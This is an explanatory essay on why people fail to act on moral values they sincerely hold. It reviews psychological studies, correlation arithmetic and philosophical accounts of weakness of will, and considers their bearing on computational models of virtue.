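# Why people fail to act on moral values they sincerely hold, and what this means for computational models of virtue

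## What the gap between values and behaviour is

The values–behaviour gap is the difference between the moral values a person sincerely holds and what that person does when a situation calls for acting on them. The gap, or part of it, also has other names. In *Bridging the Divide*, Stephens writes that philosophers call it the "Thought/Action problem" and psychologists call it the "judgment-action gap", and gives the example of students who cheat although they believe that cheating is wrong. The puzzle is much older than these names. Socrates is traditionally said to have taught that whoever knows what is good will do it, and the Apostle Paul complained to the Romans that he did not do what he wanted to do and did what he hated. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues (2019) open their review of the problem, *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education*, with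 Paul's complaint.

In an invented case, a woman named Nora believes that nobody should be lured into danger. She has believed it since she was a teenager, stories of people tricked into harm make her angry, and nobody who knows her doubts that she means it. A researcher whose work she respects asks her to write an invitation to recruit volunteers for an experiment. He tells her that the experiment will probably harm some of them, and asks her to make the invitation sound enthusiastic and leave out the harm. He does not threaten her or pay her, and she could say no, but she writes it.

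### Where the break can fall

Nora's story involves a moral value, a moral judgment, an intention and an act, which are easy to confuse. Her moral value is a lasting, general conviction that some kind of conduct or outcome is morally important, and she holds it even when nothing tests it. A moral judgment is about what is right in one situation, such as "I ought not to write this invitation." An intention is a decision about what to do, such as "I will tell him no." The act is what she actually does, which is to write the invitation.

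A person can fail at any point between holding a value and acting on it. Nora may never judge whether the task conflicts with her value. She sees a writing task from a man she trusts and does not ask herself whether she is luring anybody into danger. Strictly speaking, there is then no gap between her judgment and her action, since she made no judgment, which is a reason to prefer the wider name, "the gap between values and behaviour". Alternatively, she may ask herself the question and judge the invitation acceptable because the research is valuable and adults can look after themselves.

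She may judge that she ought not to write it and still not decide to refuse. The cheating students fit this case, at least if they believe that cheating on this test is wrong and not only that cheating is wrong in general.

Or Nora decides to refuse, goes to the researcher's office to tell him, and comes out having agreed. Psychologists have often studied this last gap, between deciding and acting, outside morality, for instance in people who intend to exercise but don't. In *Bridging the Intention-Behaviour 'Gap'*, Godin, Conner and Sheeran (2005) analysed six sets of data on smoking, speeding, exercise and universal precautions against infection. People whose intentions matched their moral norm, their sense of what they ought to do, were more likely to perform the behaviour than people whose intentions matched their attitude towards it. So moral conviction may help people act on their decisions,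 though exercising is a very different test from the one Nora faced.

The sequence is a way to sort failures. People need not go through it step by step, and some good acts seem to skip most of it. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* illustrates this with the parable of the Good Samaritan, who feels compassion for a wounded stranger and helps him with no sign of deliberation. The priest and the Levite walk past the stranger, although their professions would have given them the most practice in moral judgment.

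### What a virtue would require

A person who reliably closed this gap would have a virtue. Watts (2024), in *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue*, quotes a four-part definition of virtue from the psychologist Blaine Fowers and his colleagues. A virtue shows in behaviour, rests on knowledge about the virtue, comes with motivation and emotion that agree with it, and expresses a stable disposition. Nora has the knowledge, and her anger at such stories suggests she has much of the emotion, but that afternoon she lacks the behaviour. We can't tell from one afternoon whether she also lacks the disposition.

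*Virtue Theory*, a later book chapter by Fowers and his co-authors, distinguishes behaviour from action. Behaviour is activity that need not involve any particular knowledge or motive. Action combines behaviour with knowledge, emotion and motivation, and it counts as virtuous only when all these components are present. If Nora had turned the researcher down because she was busy, no volunteer would have come to harm through her, but her refusal would not have shown virtue.

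The standard is demanding but does not require perfection. The same chapter allows that tiredness, distraction or plain error can make even a very good person act out of character. It does require consistency over time, which most studies of virtue cannot check because they question people only once. *The Four Components of Virtue* (Fowers, Cokelet and Leonhardt, 2024) replaces disposition in the list of components with practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it well. Disposition remains part of the account, since the paper still classes virtues as acquired traits. On either list, a sincerely held value is only one part of a virtue, and a person can have that part without the rest.

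### Kohlberg's expectation and Blasi's review

Lawrence Kohlberg, of Harvard, did more than any other psychologist to make the gap between values and behaviour a research problem. He dismissed lists of admirable traits as a "bag of virtues". In a 1971 talk, *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, he complained that everyone's list is different and that what one person calls integrity, another calls stubbornness. He studied moral reasoning instead. His interviewers told people about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. Heinz cannot afford the one drug that might save her, because the druggist charges ten times what it costs to make, so he breaks in and steals it. The interviewers asked whether he should have done so. Kohlberg cared less about the answer than about the reasons for it, which he sorted into six stages. These run from fear of punishment, through concern for other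 people's approval and for law, to universal principles of justice.

Kohlberg expected people's stage of moral reasoning to show in their conduct. Darnell and colleagues quote his slogan, "he who knows the good chooses the good". On a strict reading, a single person like Nora would refute it, if she judged rightly and still failed to act. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, describes a milder hypothesis: behaviour should become more consistent, predictable and responsible at the higher stages, because the standards people use there are more stable. For example, someone at stage 3 decides by other people's feelings, which vary from case to case, while someone at stage 4 looks to fixed rules. Testing this hypothesis requires a correlation across many people, so one person's failure to act does not refute it.

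Kohlberg's talk also includes a survey result that resembles the gap. In a representative sample of American adults, 75% said it was wrong for Heinz to steal the drug, though most said they might do it. The survey recorded only what people predicted they would do. Also, an act that goes against a judgment isn't always a simple failure to live by one's values, since a husband who steals to save his wife may be putting her life above the druggist's property, and so acting on one of his values at the expense of another.

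Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed studies, 75 by Crain's count, that compared moral reasoning with delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behaviour. Blasi concluded that on the whole they seemed to support Kohlberg's side, with qualifications that differed by area.

Psychologists now mostly remember Blasi's review as bad news for Kohlberg. Darnell and colleagues present it as the challenge that forced the field to look beyond reasoning. They sum it up by citing a 2004 paper by Lawrence Walker for the claim that moral reasoning accounts for only 10% of the variance in moral behaviour. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, call Blasi's work a narrative synthesis, meaning that he weighed the studies in prose without pooling them statistically, so the 10% is probably best read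 as a rough estimate. The figure also concerns people's reasoning rather than the values they hold. A stage score records how someone argues, and two people at different stages can believe with equal sincerity that stealing is wrong.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities go together. It is 0 when they have no linear relation, 1 when the data fall exactly on a rising straight line and −1 when they fall exactly on a descending one. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other "explains", where variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. A correlation of 0.3 therefore explains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, of the variance, and a correlation of about 0.32 explains 10%.

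In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) argue that nine per cent sounds like almost nothing because the correlation has been squared. They borrow an example in which someone tosses a nickel (5 cents) and a dime (10 cents) and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The winnings correlate 0.45 with the nickel's result and 0.89 with the dime's, a ratio of about one to two, which matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime appear to matter four times as much as the nickel.

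Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, written with Donald Rubin, proposed turning the correlation into two percentages instead. Applied to the gap, it works like this. Imagine 200 people, of whom 100 hold a value strongly and 100 weakly, and suppose that 100 of the 200 act on it. Let *a* be the number of strong holders who act. Because every row and column of the table adds up to 100, the formula for a correlation between two yes-or-no variables shrinks, as Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, set out, to

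*r* = *a*/50 − 1, and so *a* = 50 + 50*r*.

With a correlation of *r* = 0.3, 65 of the 100 people who hold the value strongly act on it, compared with 35 of the 100 who hold it weakly. The 10% of variance given in the summary of Blasi corresponds to 66 and 34.

Those percentages hold when the value and the act are both yes-or-no variables. Often, though, researchers have graded scores for both and split each set at the middle into two halves. Funder and Ozer note in a footnote that a correlation of 0.3 between such scores then gives percentages closer to 60 and 40.

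Randolph and Edmondson also report a more serious complaint, which is that the display assumes that exactly half of people act, and that readers may take its artificial percentages for real ones. For the gap this matters a great deal. Keep the correlation at 0.3, keep half of the people as strong holders, and change only how many people act overall. The arithmetic gives:

| Share of all people who act | Strong holders who act | Weak holders who act | Strong holders who fail to act |
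| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 1% |

The correlation is the same in every row, but four out of five people who hold the value strongly fail to act on it in the top row, and hardly any do in the bottom row. A correlation measures how much the behaviour of people who hold a value strongly differs from that of people who hold it weakly. To find out how many people fall short of their own values, researchers have to count them directly.

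A correlation of 0.3 is also not small for psychology. Funder and Ozer cite an average of 0.21 across published findings in social psychology, which they think is too high because journals favour striking results. For comparison, the correlation between taking a drug such as ibuprofen and pain relief is 0.14, and the correlation between height and weight in American adults is 0.44. Small effects can also add up over many occasions. A baseball player's skill correlates only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat, but a player bats about 550 times in a season, which is enough for better hitters to win games. If Nora's value slightly influences each choice she makes, it might barely help predict what she does this afternoon but still make a visible difference to how she lives.

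### Five explanations

Even on a generous reading, moral reasoning leaves most of the variation in conduct unexplained. Some of that variation must be measurement error. There are five main explanations for the rest, and Nora's afternoon could illustrate any of them. First, her will may have failed, so that she wrote the invitation even though she judged that she should refuse and was free to do so. Second, she may not have applied her value to the request, because she did not notice that it was relevant or talked herself out of noticing. Third, the situation may have outweighed her character, in which case most people, whatever they valued, would have written the same invitation if a respected man had asked them face to face. Fourth, she may not have held the value as she professed it, and may have cared less about other people's safety than about seeming to care. Fifth, she may have believed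 in the value, but it was not yet part of who she took herself to be, which is roughly the view that Blasi went on to develop. Each explanation identifies a different cause, so each suggests a different remedy.

The disagreement matters for computational models of virtue because a program needs a definite link between the values it represents and the choices it makes. A programmer could write that link so that the program always acts on its values, but Watts argues that a model of human virtue would have to include the difficulty people have in acting on theirs. To model that difficulty, the programmer needs to know where it arises.

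## How large the gap is when it is measured

The ideal way to measure the gap would be to establish what each person values, wait for a situation that calls on those values, and observe what the person does. This takes a long time, and a suitable situation may never arise, so most researchers use quicker methods. Some compare what people predict they will do with what they actually do. Others correlate answers to a values questionnaire with behaviour, or give some people a hypothetical choice and others the same choice for real.

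### Predicted and actual conduct

Nora is invented, but Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange made almost the same request of 149 students at VU University Amsterdam, in an experiment they reported in 2012. A stern, formally dressed experimenter met each student alone and asked for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study of sensory deprivation in Rome. He said that all six participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had kept them in because stopping would have spoiled the data. He wanted to repeat the study in Amsterdam on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and he asked the student to write an invitation to the friends they had just named. The invitation had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it could not mention the harm. Unlike Nora's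 researcher, he hinted at paid work of the same kind later.

The students had time and privacy to refuse. Each spent three minutes alone to think about whether to write the invitation, then seven minutes alone at a computer, next to a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a university research committee. Even so, 114 of the 149 (76.5%) wrote the invitation and reported nothing. Another 21 (14.1%) refused, and 14 (9.4%) reported the experimenter. Nine of those 14 had written the invitation first, so 123 students (83%) wrote it in total.

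The researchers also gave 138 other students at the same university a detailed description of the situation and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% said they would comply, while 31.9% expected to refuse and 64.5% to report the experimenter. When they were asked about the average student at their university, they predicted 18.8% compliance, which was still far off. Stanley Milgram had found a similarly large gap between what people predicted and what people did in his obedience experiments.

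Almost nothing the researchers measured about the 149 students distinguished the three groups, except that students who reported the experimenter tended to have more religious faith than those who complied or simply refused. The researchers called this only a trend. They found no significant differences on a 60-item questionnaire covering six broad personality traits, or on a test of social value orientation, which classifies people as prosocial, individualistic or competitive from nine choices about dividing a good between themselves and someone else. But only 35 students refused or reported, too few to detect anything except large differences, and the researchers themselves thought they would have needed more than 250 participants. The social value orientation test also left out 28 students whose choices fitted no type.

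Social value orientation is an imperfect measure of moral values. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) compared the two in 1,655 university students. Prosocial students put more weight than the others on benevolence and on universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people, but they also put more weight on conformity. These values might have conflicted in the Amsterdam laboratory, where a prosocial student may have cared more about the friends on the list but also found it harder to defy the man who was asking.

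People also overestimate how well they will behave in ordinary life, when nobody in authority is pressing them to do the wrong thing. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported in 2000 that 83% of the students they asked predicted they would buy a daffodil in a charity sale, but only 43% bought one, even though it cost little.

People can also behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould gave University of Toronto students 15 tedious sums and promised them $5 for getting at least ten right. Because of a supposed software glitch, pressing the space bar showed the answer, and the students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. On average they cheated on 0.96 of the 15 problems. Other students, who were shown the same problems and asked for each one whether they would look at the answer, predicted cheating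 on an average of 4.82. The main comparison involved only 39 people, but a pilot study with more than a hundred had produced a difference of about the same size.

Teper and her co-authors attribute the result to emotion. Sensors recorded the students' bodily arousal during the task, although the screen had told them recording was over. Students who faced the real temptation were more aroused than those who only imagined it, and the more aroused people were, the less they cheated or predicted cheating. Someone calmly answering a hypothetical question may not foresee how uncomfortable cheating will feel.

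The explanation is plausible, but the data support it only loosely. The study did not manipulate students' arousal. The strong correlation between skin response and cheating (−0.59) pools students who had the chance to cheat with those who only predicted what they would do, so it partly repeats the finding that the first group was more aroused and cheated less than the second group predicted. Skin responses also did not differ reliably between students who could cheat and a third group who did the same sums without the option, so some of the arousal may have come from the arithmetic. The heart measures did differ between those two groups, which supports the explanation. The researchers suggest that emotion in the moment sometimes supports moral behaviour and sometimes undermines it, and they do not think that people always underestimate themselves.

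Expressed as the share of occasions on which people did the right thing, the three results look like this:

| Situation | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to write the invitation, or reporting the experimenter | 96% of students | 23% of students |
| Buying a charity daffodil | 83% of students | 43% of students |
| Doing the sums without looking at the answers | 68% of problems | 94% of problems |

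People's predictions may have erred in different directions because in each case they overestimated how readily they would do something out of the ordinary. For the Amsterdam students, that meant breaking off a task a researcher had given them, and for the daffodil buyers it meant stopping to get out their money. In Toronto it meant cheating. Three situations are too few to establish this explanation, but they are enough to show that the error in people's predictions has no fixed direction.

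### Values questionnaires and behaviour

Predictions show what people think they will do, which is different from what they value. To measure values, psychologists mostly use questionnaires based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. They fall into four groups: self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement), and conservation (tradition, security and conformity) is opposite openness to change. Only some of these are moral values in the sense used here, and self-transcendence comes closest.

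Feldman, Chao and colleagues, in *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, used three methods to relate all four groups to unethical conduct, so what people say can be compared with what they do. They first combined data from 12 samples, with 105,928 people in total, in a meta-analysis. Then they paid 135 Indian workers on an online labour platform ten cents for a survey and offered them another two cents if they lived in the European Union. None of them did, so anyone who claimed the bonus was lying. Finally, they analysed the Facebook posts of 1,024 people for wording that earlier research had linked to lying, such as rarely using "I" and often expressing negative emotions.

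| Values | Finding unethical acts acceptable | Lying for two cents | Deceptive wording on Facebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-enhancement | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Openness to change | 0.20 | no clear correlation | 0.08 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.25 | no clear correlation | −0.07 |
| Conservation | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.09 |

The 0.31 in the first column mostly links one opinion to another and involves no measure of conduct. About 97% of the people in that column came from two large international surveys, which asked how wrong or how justifiable it is to do things like cheat on taxes or buy stolen goods. Feldman and colleagues also corrected those correlations for the unreliability of the questionnaires, which makes them larger, while the other two columns hold raw correlations. The decline from left to right therefore doesn't by itself show that values predict talk better than conduct.

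The middle column comes closest to a direct observation of moral failure, but its correlation is imprecise because the sample was only 135 people. The 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.03 to 0.36, so the true figure could be as high as the one for attitudes. The right-hand column has a large sample but a crude measure, since the word patterns identified lies correctly at most 67% of the time in the research that produced them. Some of the drop to 0.10 must come from this measurement error.

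The lack of a correlation for self-transcendence is easier to understand. Lying to a research funder about where you live breaks a rule without hurting anyone in particular, and Feldman and colleagues had expected concern for others to matter little in that case. If they are right, how well a value predicts behaviour depends on whether the behaviour bears on that value, which is easy to forget when reading an average.

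Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues found the same dependence in games played for real money, which they report in *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions*. They analysed 41 samples with 1,289 people from China, Finland, Germany, Israel and the West Bank. In a trust game, one player sends money to a second, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. Universalism predicted how much people sent back and whether they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating. It did not predict how much the first player sent in the trust game. Lönnqvist and colleagues argue that people return money mainly out of fairness to the other player, while sending it can serve conflicting values. Someone hoping for a profit might send the same amount as someone being generous. Since 39 of the 41 samples had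 never been published, selective publication of striking findings probably had little effect on the results.

The numbers are smaller for everyday behaviour. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) reviewed earlier studies and found that the significant correlations between moral values and behaviour did not exceed the range of 0.2 to 0.3, or 4 to 9% of the variance. They suspected that even these figures were too high, because studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. Their own surveys support this. They asked people how much considerations such as suffering and unfairness matter to them when they judge right and wrong, and what they had recently done. People who cared more about these considerations were not reliably more likely to volunteer or to provide unpaid care for a sick or elderly person.

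During the Dutch lockdown in the spring of 2020, van den Berg and colleagues asked people how strictly they washed their hands, kept their distance and stayed away from vulnerable people. Adding four moral values to age, sex and education raised the explained variance in these behaviours by between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. The scales were short and rather unreliable, which may have lowered these figures, although the researchers found much the same when they entered each question separately.

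These results are striking because all the behaviour was self-reported, which should make the link look stronger. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* points out that people like to appear consistent, so their professed values agree better with the behaviour they report than with their real behaviour or with what others report about them.

But people who value care and do no voluntary work are not necessarily failing to act on that value. Only 8% of the people in the survey volunteered for the kinds of organisation it listed, and the rest may have looked after their neighbours or given money. Similarly, people who care about fairness and eat chicken may not think that fairness extends to chickens. In the study by van den Berg and colleagues, stated concern for animals predicted what people ate somewhat better than general values did. Part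 of the apparent gap therefore comes from asking about a broad value and then measuring one specific act.

Some values also predict behaviour better than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies of common, recurrent behaviour. Tradition and stimulation, the wish for excitement, were strongly related to behaviour, universalism moderately, and benevolence only marginally. Benevolence is the value closest to ordinary kindness, and its relation to behaviour can be weak even if people who value kindness are kind. If nearly everybody helps a friend who asks, those who care a great deal about benevolence can't help much more often than others do. The bottom row of the earlier table shows the same pattern, with a modest correlation and almost no failures.

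An average correlation can also hide a stronger link between values and behaviour among the people who care most. Lee, Bardi and colleagues propose in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that values are more closely tied to behaviour among people who consider them very important than among people who consider them unimportant. That seems reasonable, since someone who ranks a value eighth out of ten will probably act on it about as rarely as someone who ranks it ninth. The top of the scale matters most for measuring the gap, because we don't expect people to live by values they hardly hold.

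The correlations may be weak, but their direction is fairly clear. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) used data from 176,216 people in 78 countries and found that orientations towards other people, including socially focused values, generally went with more prosocial and less antisocial behaviour and attitudes.

### Imagined and real choices

People give up nothing when they answer a questionnaire or predict their own conduct. To find out how much this matters, some researchers give two groups the same choice but make it real for only one. The Toronto arithmetic experiment was one such test, and others have put more at stake than its five dollars.

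In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let volunteers keep money on condition that another person received painful electric shocks. Those who believed the shocks and the money were real kept much more of it than those who merely imagined the choice. The imagined choices came closer to the real ones when the researchers described the situation more fully, which suggests that some of the difference comes from thin descriptions. A person who reads one sentence about shocks and money has to imagine the rest, and may leave out how attractive the money would be.

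The Toronto results do not fit this very well. Teper and her co-authors had forecasters go through all 15 math problems to see exactly what they would face, whereas forecasters in the pilot study had made a single overall prediction. The gap between forecast and conduct was almost the same both times, at 0.98 and 0.96 standard deviations. Seeing the problems evidently did not give people what they were missing, as one would expect if they were missing a feeling.

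Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets based a 2018 experiment on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Students stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. They believed that the five mice were about to get a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse was shocked.) Of the students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about the choice said they would press it. Among those who faced the cages, answers to written trolley problems did not predict who would press.

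It is hard to say which group behaved better. Someone who thinks only the amount of suffering matters will approve of the 84%, but someone who thinks it wrong to direct harm at an innocent creature will not. The experiment shows that imagined choices are a poor guide to real ones, but it shows a gap between values and behaviour only for students whose choice went against their own view of what was right. The written problems also failed to predict behaviour, but this is not strong evidence against them, because they were about people and each student made only a single decision about mice.

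### What inflates the gap and what hides it

In Amsterdam, one group of students predicted what they would do and a different group acted. If the two groups were alike, 96.4% of those who acted would have predicted that they would not comply. At most 3.6% of them could then have complied as they expected, so at least 73% of the whole group complied when they would have predicted otherwise. Chance differences between two groups of about 140 students cannot explain a figure that large. Asking the same students to predict and then act would have created a different problem, because those who had just said they would refuse might have felt bound to do so.

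A more serious problem is that the students were asked what they would do, but not what they ought to do or how much they cared about it. Some may have predicted that they would refuse because they had a flattering picture of themselves. Tappin and McKay's *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior* suggests that such a picture may be a poor guide to behavior. In two studies with more than 800 people each, participants rated themselves against the average person on traits such as honesty and fairness. How far they rated themselves above average was almost unrelated to how much money they entrusted to, returned to or shared with a stranger. The starting sums were only 20 or 30 cents, so the result may not hold where more is at stake.

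In the Toronto experiment, confusing predictions with values changes the conclusion completely. Students who predicted that they would look at five answers may still have thought cheating was wrong. If nearly all the students thought so, the values–behaviour gap among those who did the sums was about one problem in 15, and the forecasters were wrong only about its size. The students who did the sums behaved slightly worse than their values required, but much better than predicted.

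Measuring single acts makes the link between values and behaviour look weaker than it is. In *Don't Mind the Gap Between Values and Action* (2011), Maio explains that a person's values predict a specific action poorly, but that the gap narrows when researchers add up many relevant actions. Someone who cares deeply about the environment may fly on holiday but still do more to protect it over a year than a neighbour who doesn't care.

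The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that a value correlates *r* with each of *k* acts, and that any two of the acts correlate *c* with each other. If the acts vary equally from person to person, the value's correlation with their total is

*R* = *kr* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.2, the correlation rises from 0.20 for a single act to 0.38 for ten and 0.44 for a hundred. It rises because chance influences on each act, such as a bad mood or a missed bus, partly cancel out, while the influence of the value does not. However, the correlation cannot rise above *r*/√*c*, which is 0.45 here, no matter how many acts are counted, because the acts also share causes unrelated to the value.

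Adding up people's acts helps predict how they will differ over a year, but it doesn't remove any of their failures. Even if Nora is kinder than most people over those twelve months, writing the invitation still counts as a failure.

Self-report mostly hides the gap, because people who describe both their values and their conduct can make the two agree without changing what they do. But unreliable questionnaires weaken the measured correlation between values and conduct, which makes values look less influential than they are. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, and their balance differs from study to study.

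After all this is taken into account, the correlation between a general value and one particular kind of behaviour is roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The correlations for some self-reported everyday behaviour are lower, and the one for the observed lies for two cents is in the middle of that range. At a correlation of 0.1, if half of all people act on a value, 55% of those who hold it strongly do so, compared with 45% of those who hold it weakly. The gap between predicted and actual behaviour varies far more. People fell 40 percentage points short of their predictions at the daffodil sale and 73 points short in the Amsterdam laboratory, but in Toronto they did 26 points better than predicted. None of these experiments first established what each person valued and then counted who acted against it, so they do not show how often people in general fail to act on their values.

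## First explanation: the will fails

People who have done something they think is wrong often say they knew at the time that it was wrong. Philosophers who explain the gap between values and action by weakness of will, or *akrasia*, believe them. On this view, a person can hold a value, judge correctly what it requires, be free to do it, and still do something else.

Much of the case for this view comes from ordinary experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of someone who stays on the couch watching television while judging that it is time to grade papers. She is able to get up, and she may be sincere when she says she ought to. The philosopher J. L. Austin described being tempted at a dinner to take two segments of ice cream when there was only one per person. He took both, without snatching or losing control of himself. "We often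 succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. Some philosophers, notably R. M. Hare, have denied that anyone can freely act against a judgment she really holds, but they then have to explain away many reports like these.

### Aristotle's four conditions

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes weakness of will from vice by what people want and think as well as by what they do. His main examples are bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex, but the distinction applies to other conduct too.

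| Condition | Desires | Judgment | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuous | good | right | right |
| Self-controlled | some bad | right | right |
| Weak-willed | some bad | right | wrong |
| Vicious | bad | wrong | wrong |

Someone who sees only the acts cannot tell the virtuous person from the self-controlled one, or the weak-willed person from the vicious one. The vicious person thinks he should pursue whatever pleasure is in front of him, so he lives by his values. The weak-willed person pursues it too, though he doesn't think he should. Aristotle adds that the weak-willed person tends to regret what he did, and can be cured because he has kept the right principle. He compares vice to a lasting disease such as consumption, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in bouts.

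The self-controlled person acts on her values but still lacks virtue, because virtue also requires feelings that agree with those values. The will is therefore a kind of second-best, since a person needs it only if part of her wants to do the wrong thing.

Aristotle explains how people can act against what they know by distinguishing having knowledge from using it. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have their knowledge in a sense but cannot use it, and he thinks strong anger or desire puts us in much the same state. A drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles without understanding them. In the same way, a weak-willed person can say "I shouldn't be doing this" while doing it, like an actor speaking lines.

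Aristotle also says which piece of knowledge the person loses. To act on a general belief, a person needs a second belief about the particular case. Nora's general belief is that nobody should be lured into danger, and her particular belief is that this invitation lures people into danger. If she holds both in mind together, and nothing prevents her, she refuses. In Aristotle's example, someone has a general belief that forbids tasting something sweet, but also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet. His appetite responds to the pleasantness, and he eats. He still believes in the prohibition but no longer has in mind that it applies here.

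This explains how someone can fail to act on a value and still sincerely hold it. The drawback is that the person doesn't fully know he is doing wrong when he acts, and Aristotle admits that this brings his view close to Socrates'. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, Richard Kraut considers a reading that avoids this drawback, in which emotion is sometimes simply stronger than reason. He finds it hard to defend because Aristotle says that the weak-willed person's ignorance later goes away and he regains his knowledge, which implies that he had lost it for a while.

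Aristotle allows that a judgment can come before the lapse. He describes impetuous people, who act on emotion before they can deliberate, and weak people, who deliberate and reach a conclusion but don't stand by it. This explanation relies on the second group. But his comparison with drunkenness fits rage or lust much better than it fits Austin, who seems to know perfectly well what he is doing with the ice cream.

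### Davidson's puzzle

In 1970 the American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to show how someone could act against her judgment with a clear head. He began by asking why so many people have thought it impossible. His answer was that three claims each seem true but cannot, it appears, all be true together. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. If someone wants to do A more than she wants to do B, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she does either of them intentionally.
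2. If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, then she wants to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes do B intentionally although they judge that it would be better to do A, and believe that they could.

Suppose Nora judges that refusing to write the invitation would be better than writing it. By claim 2, she wants to refuse more than she wants to write it. By claim 1, if she intentionally does either, she refuses. She therefore cannot intentionally write the invitation while judging that refusing would be better. But according to claim 3, people do intentionally act against their own judgment of what would be better.

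Davidson was certain that claim 3 is true. He also wanted to keep claim 2, because without some link between judging and wanting, it would be hard to see why anybody finds weakness of will puzzling. Nobody is puzzled when a traveller picks the more expensive of two holidays, because price is only one of the considerations that a judgment about which holiday is better is supposed to sum up.

His solution was to keep all three claims and argue that "judge" covers two different things. When Nora deliberates, she makes conditional judgments, such as "in light of the danger to the volunteers, refusing is better" and "in light of what I owe this man, writing is better". Neither settles what to do. She can then combine everything she thinks relevant into one judgment: "in light of all these considerations, refusing is better." Davidson pointed out that this judgment is still conditional. She has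 judged which action the considerations favor, but she has not yet concluded, without any "in light of", that refusing is better. He calls that last step an unconditional or all-out judgment, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), he thinks it amounts to an intention.

The contradiction disappears because claim 2 is about unconditional judgments, while the weak-willed person in claim 3 goes against a judgment that is only conditional. Nora judges that, all things considered, she should refuse to write the invitation. She then concludes unconditionally that she will write it, based on only some of the considerations, perhaps her respect for the researcher. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the reasons available to them. She has a reason to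 write the invitation but, in her own judgment, no reason to write it rather than refuse.

### Whether the solution works

The *Stanford* entry illustrates the difference between the two judgments with Hercule Poirot, who may think that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Poirot is right to hold back because more evidence may turn up, but Nora isn't waiting for anything. On Davidson's account, she goes further and concludes in favour of the other act, as if Poirot thought that all the evidence pointed to Mustard but concluded that someone else did it.

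People may well do this sometimes, but they also seem to act against their unconditional judgments, which Davidson has to rule out. In 1979, Michael Bratman gave the example of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head the next morning. A friend assumes that Sam must think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid, and that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. He seems to have already reached a conclusion and to be acting against it. Tenenbaum, in a survey of the debate, reports that many philosophers reject Davidson's view that the weak-willed person judges the worse act to be better.

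*Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) contains the blunter criticism that Davidson has only rephrased the problem. Instead of asking why Nora did not do what she judged best, we now have to ask why she did not conclude what her own reasons supported, which is no easier to answer. Davidson did show that weakness of will can be described without contradiction, but he left the failure to draw that conclusion unexplained, so his account does not explain why people fail to act on their values.

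The 1980 paper recommends dropping claim 2 instead, and several philosophers have done something similar. Alfred Mele argues that how strongly we want something can be out of line with how good we think it is, for instance because a reward that is close has more pull than we think it deserves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has described this pull mathematically. In its usual form, the present value of a reward of size *A* that will arrive after a delay *D* is

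*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Suppose that the researcher's approval is worth 5 to Nora on the day of the meeting, that a clear conscience is worth 10 but she will only feel it three days later, and that *k* is 1 per day. A week before the meeting, approval is worth 5/8, or about 0.6, and a clear conscience 10/11, or about 0.9, so she plans to refuse. In his office, approval is worth 5 and a clear conscience only 10/4, or 2.5. She agrees to write it, although nothing has changed except the date. Someone who discounted the future by a fixed percentage per day would never switch in this way.

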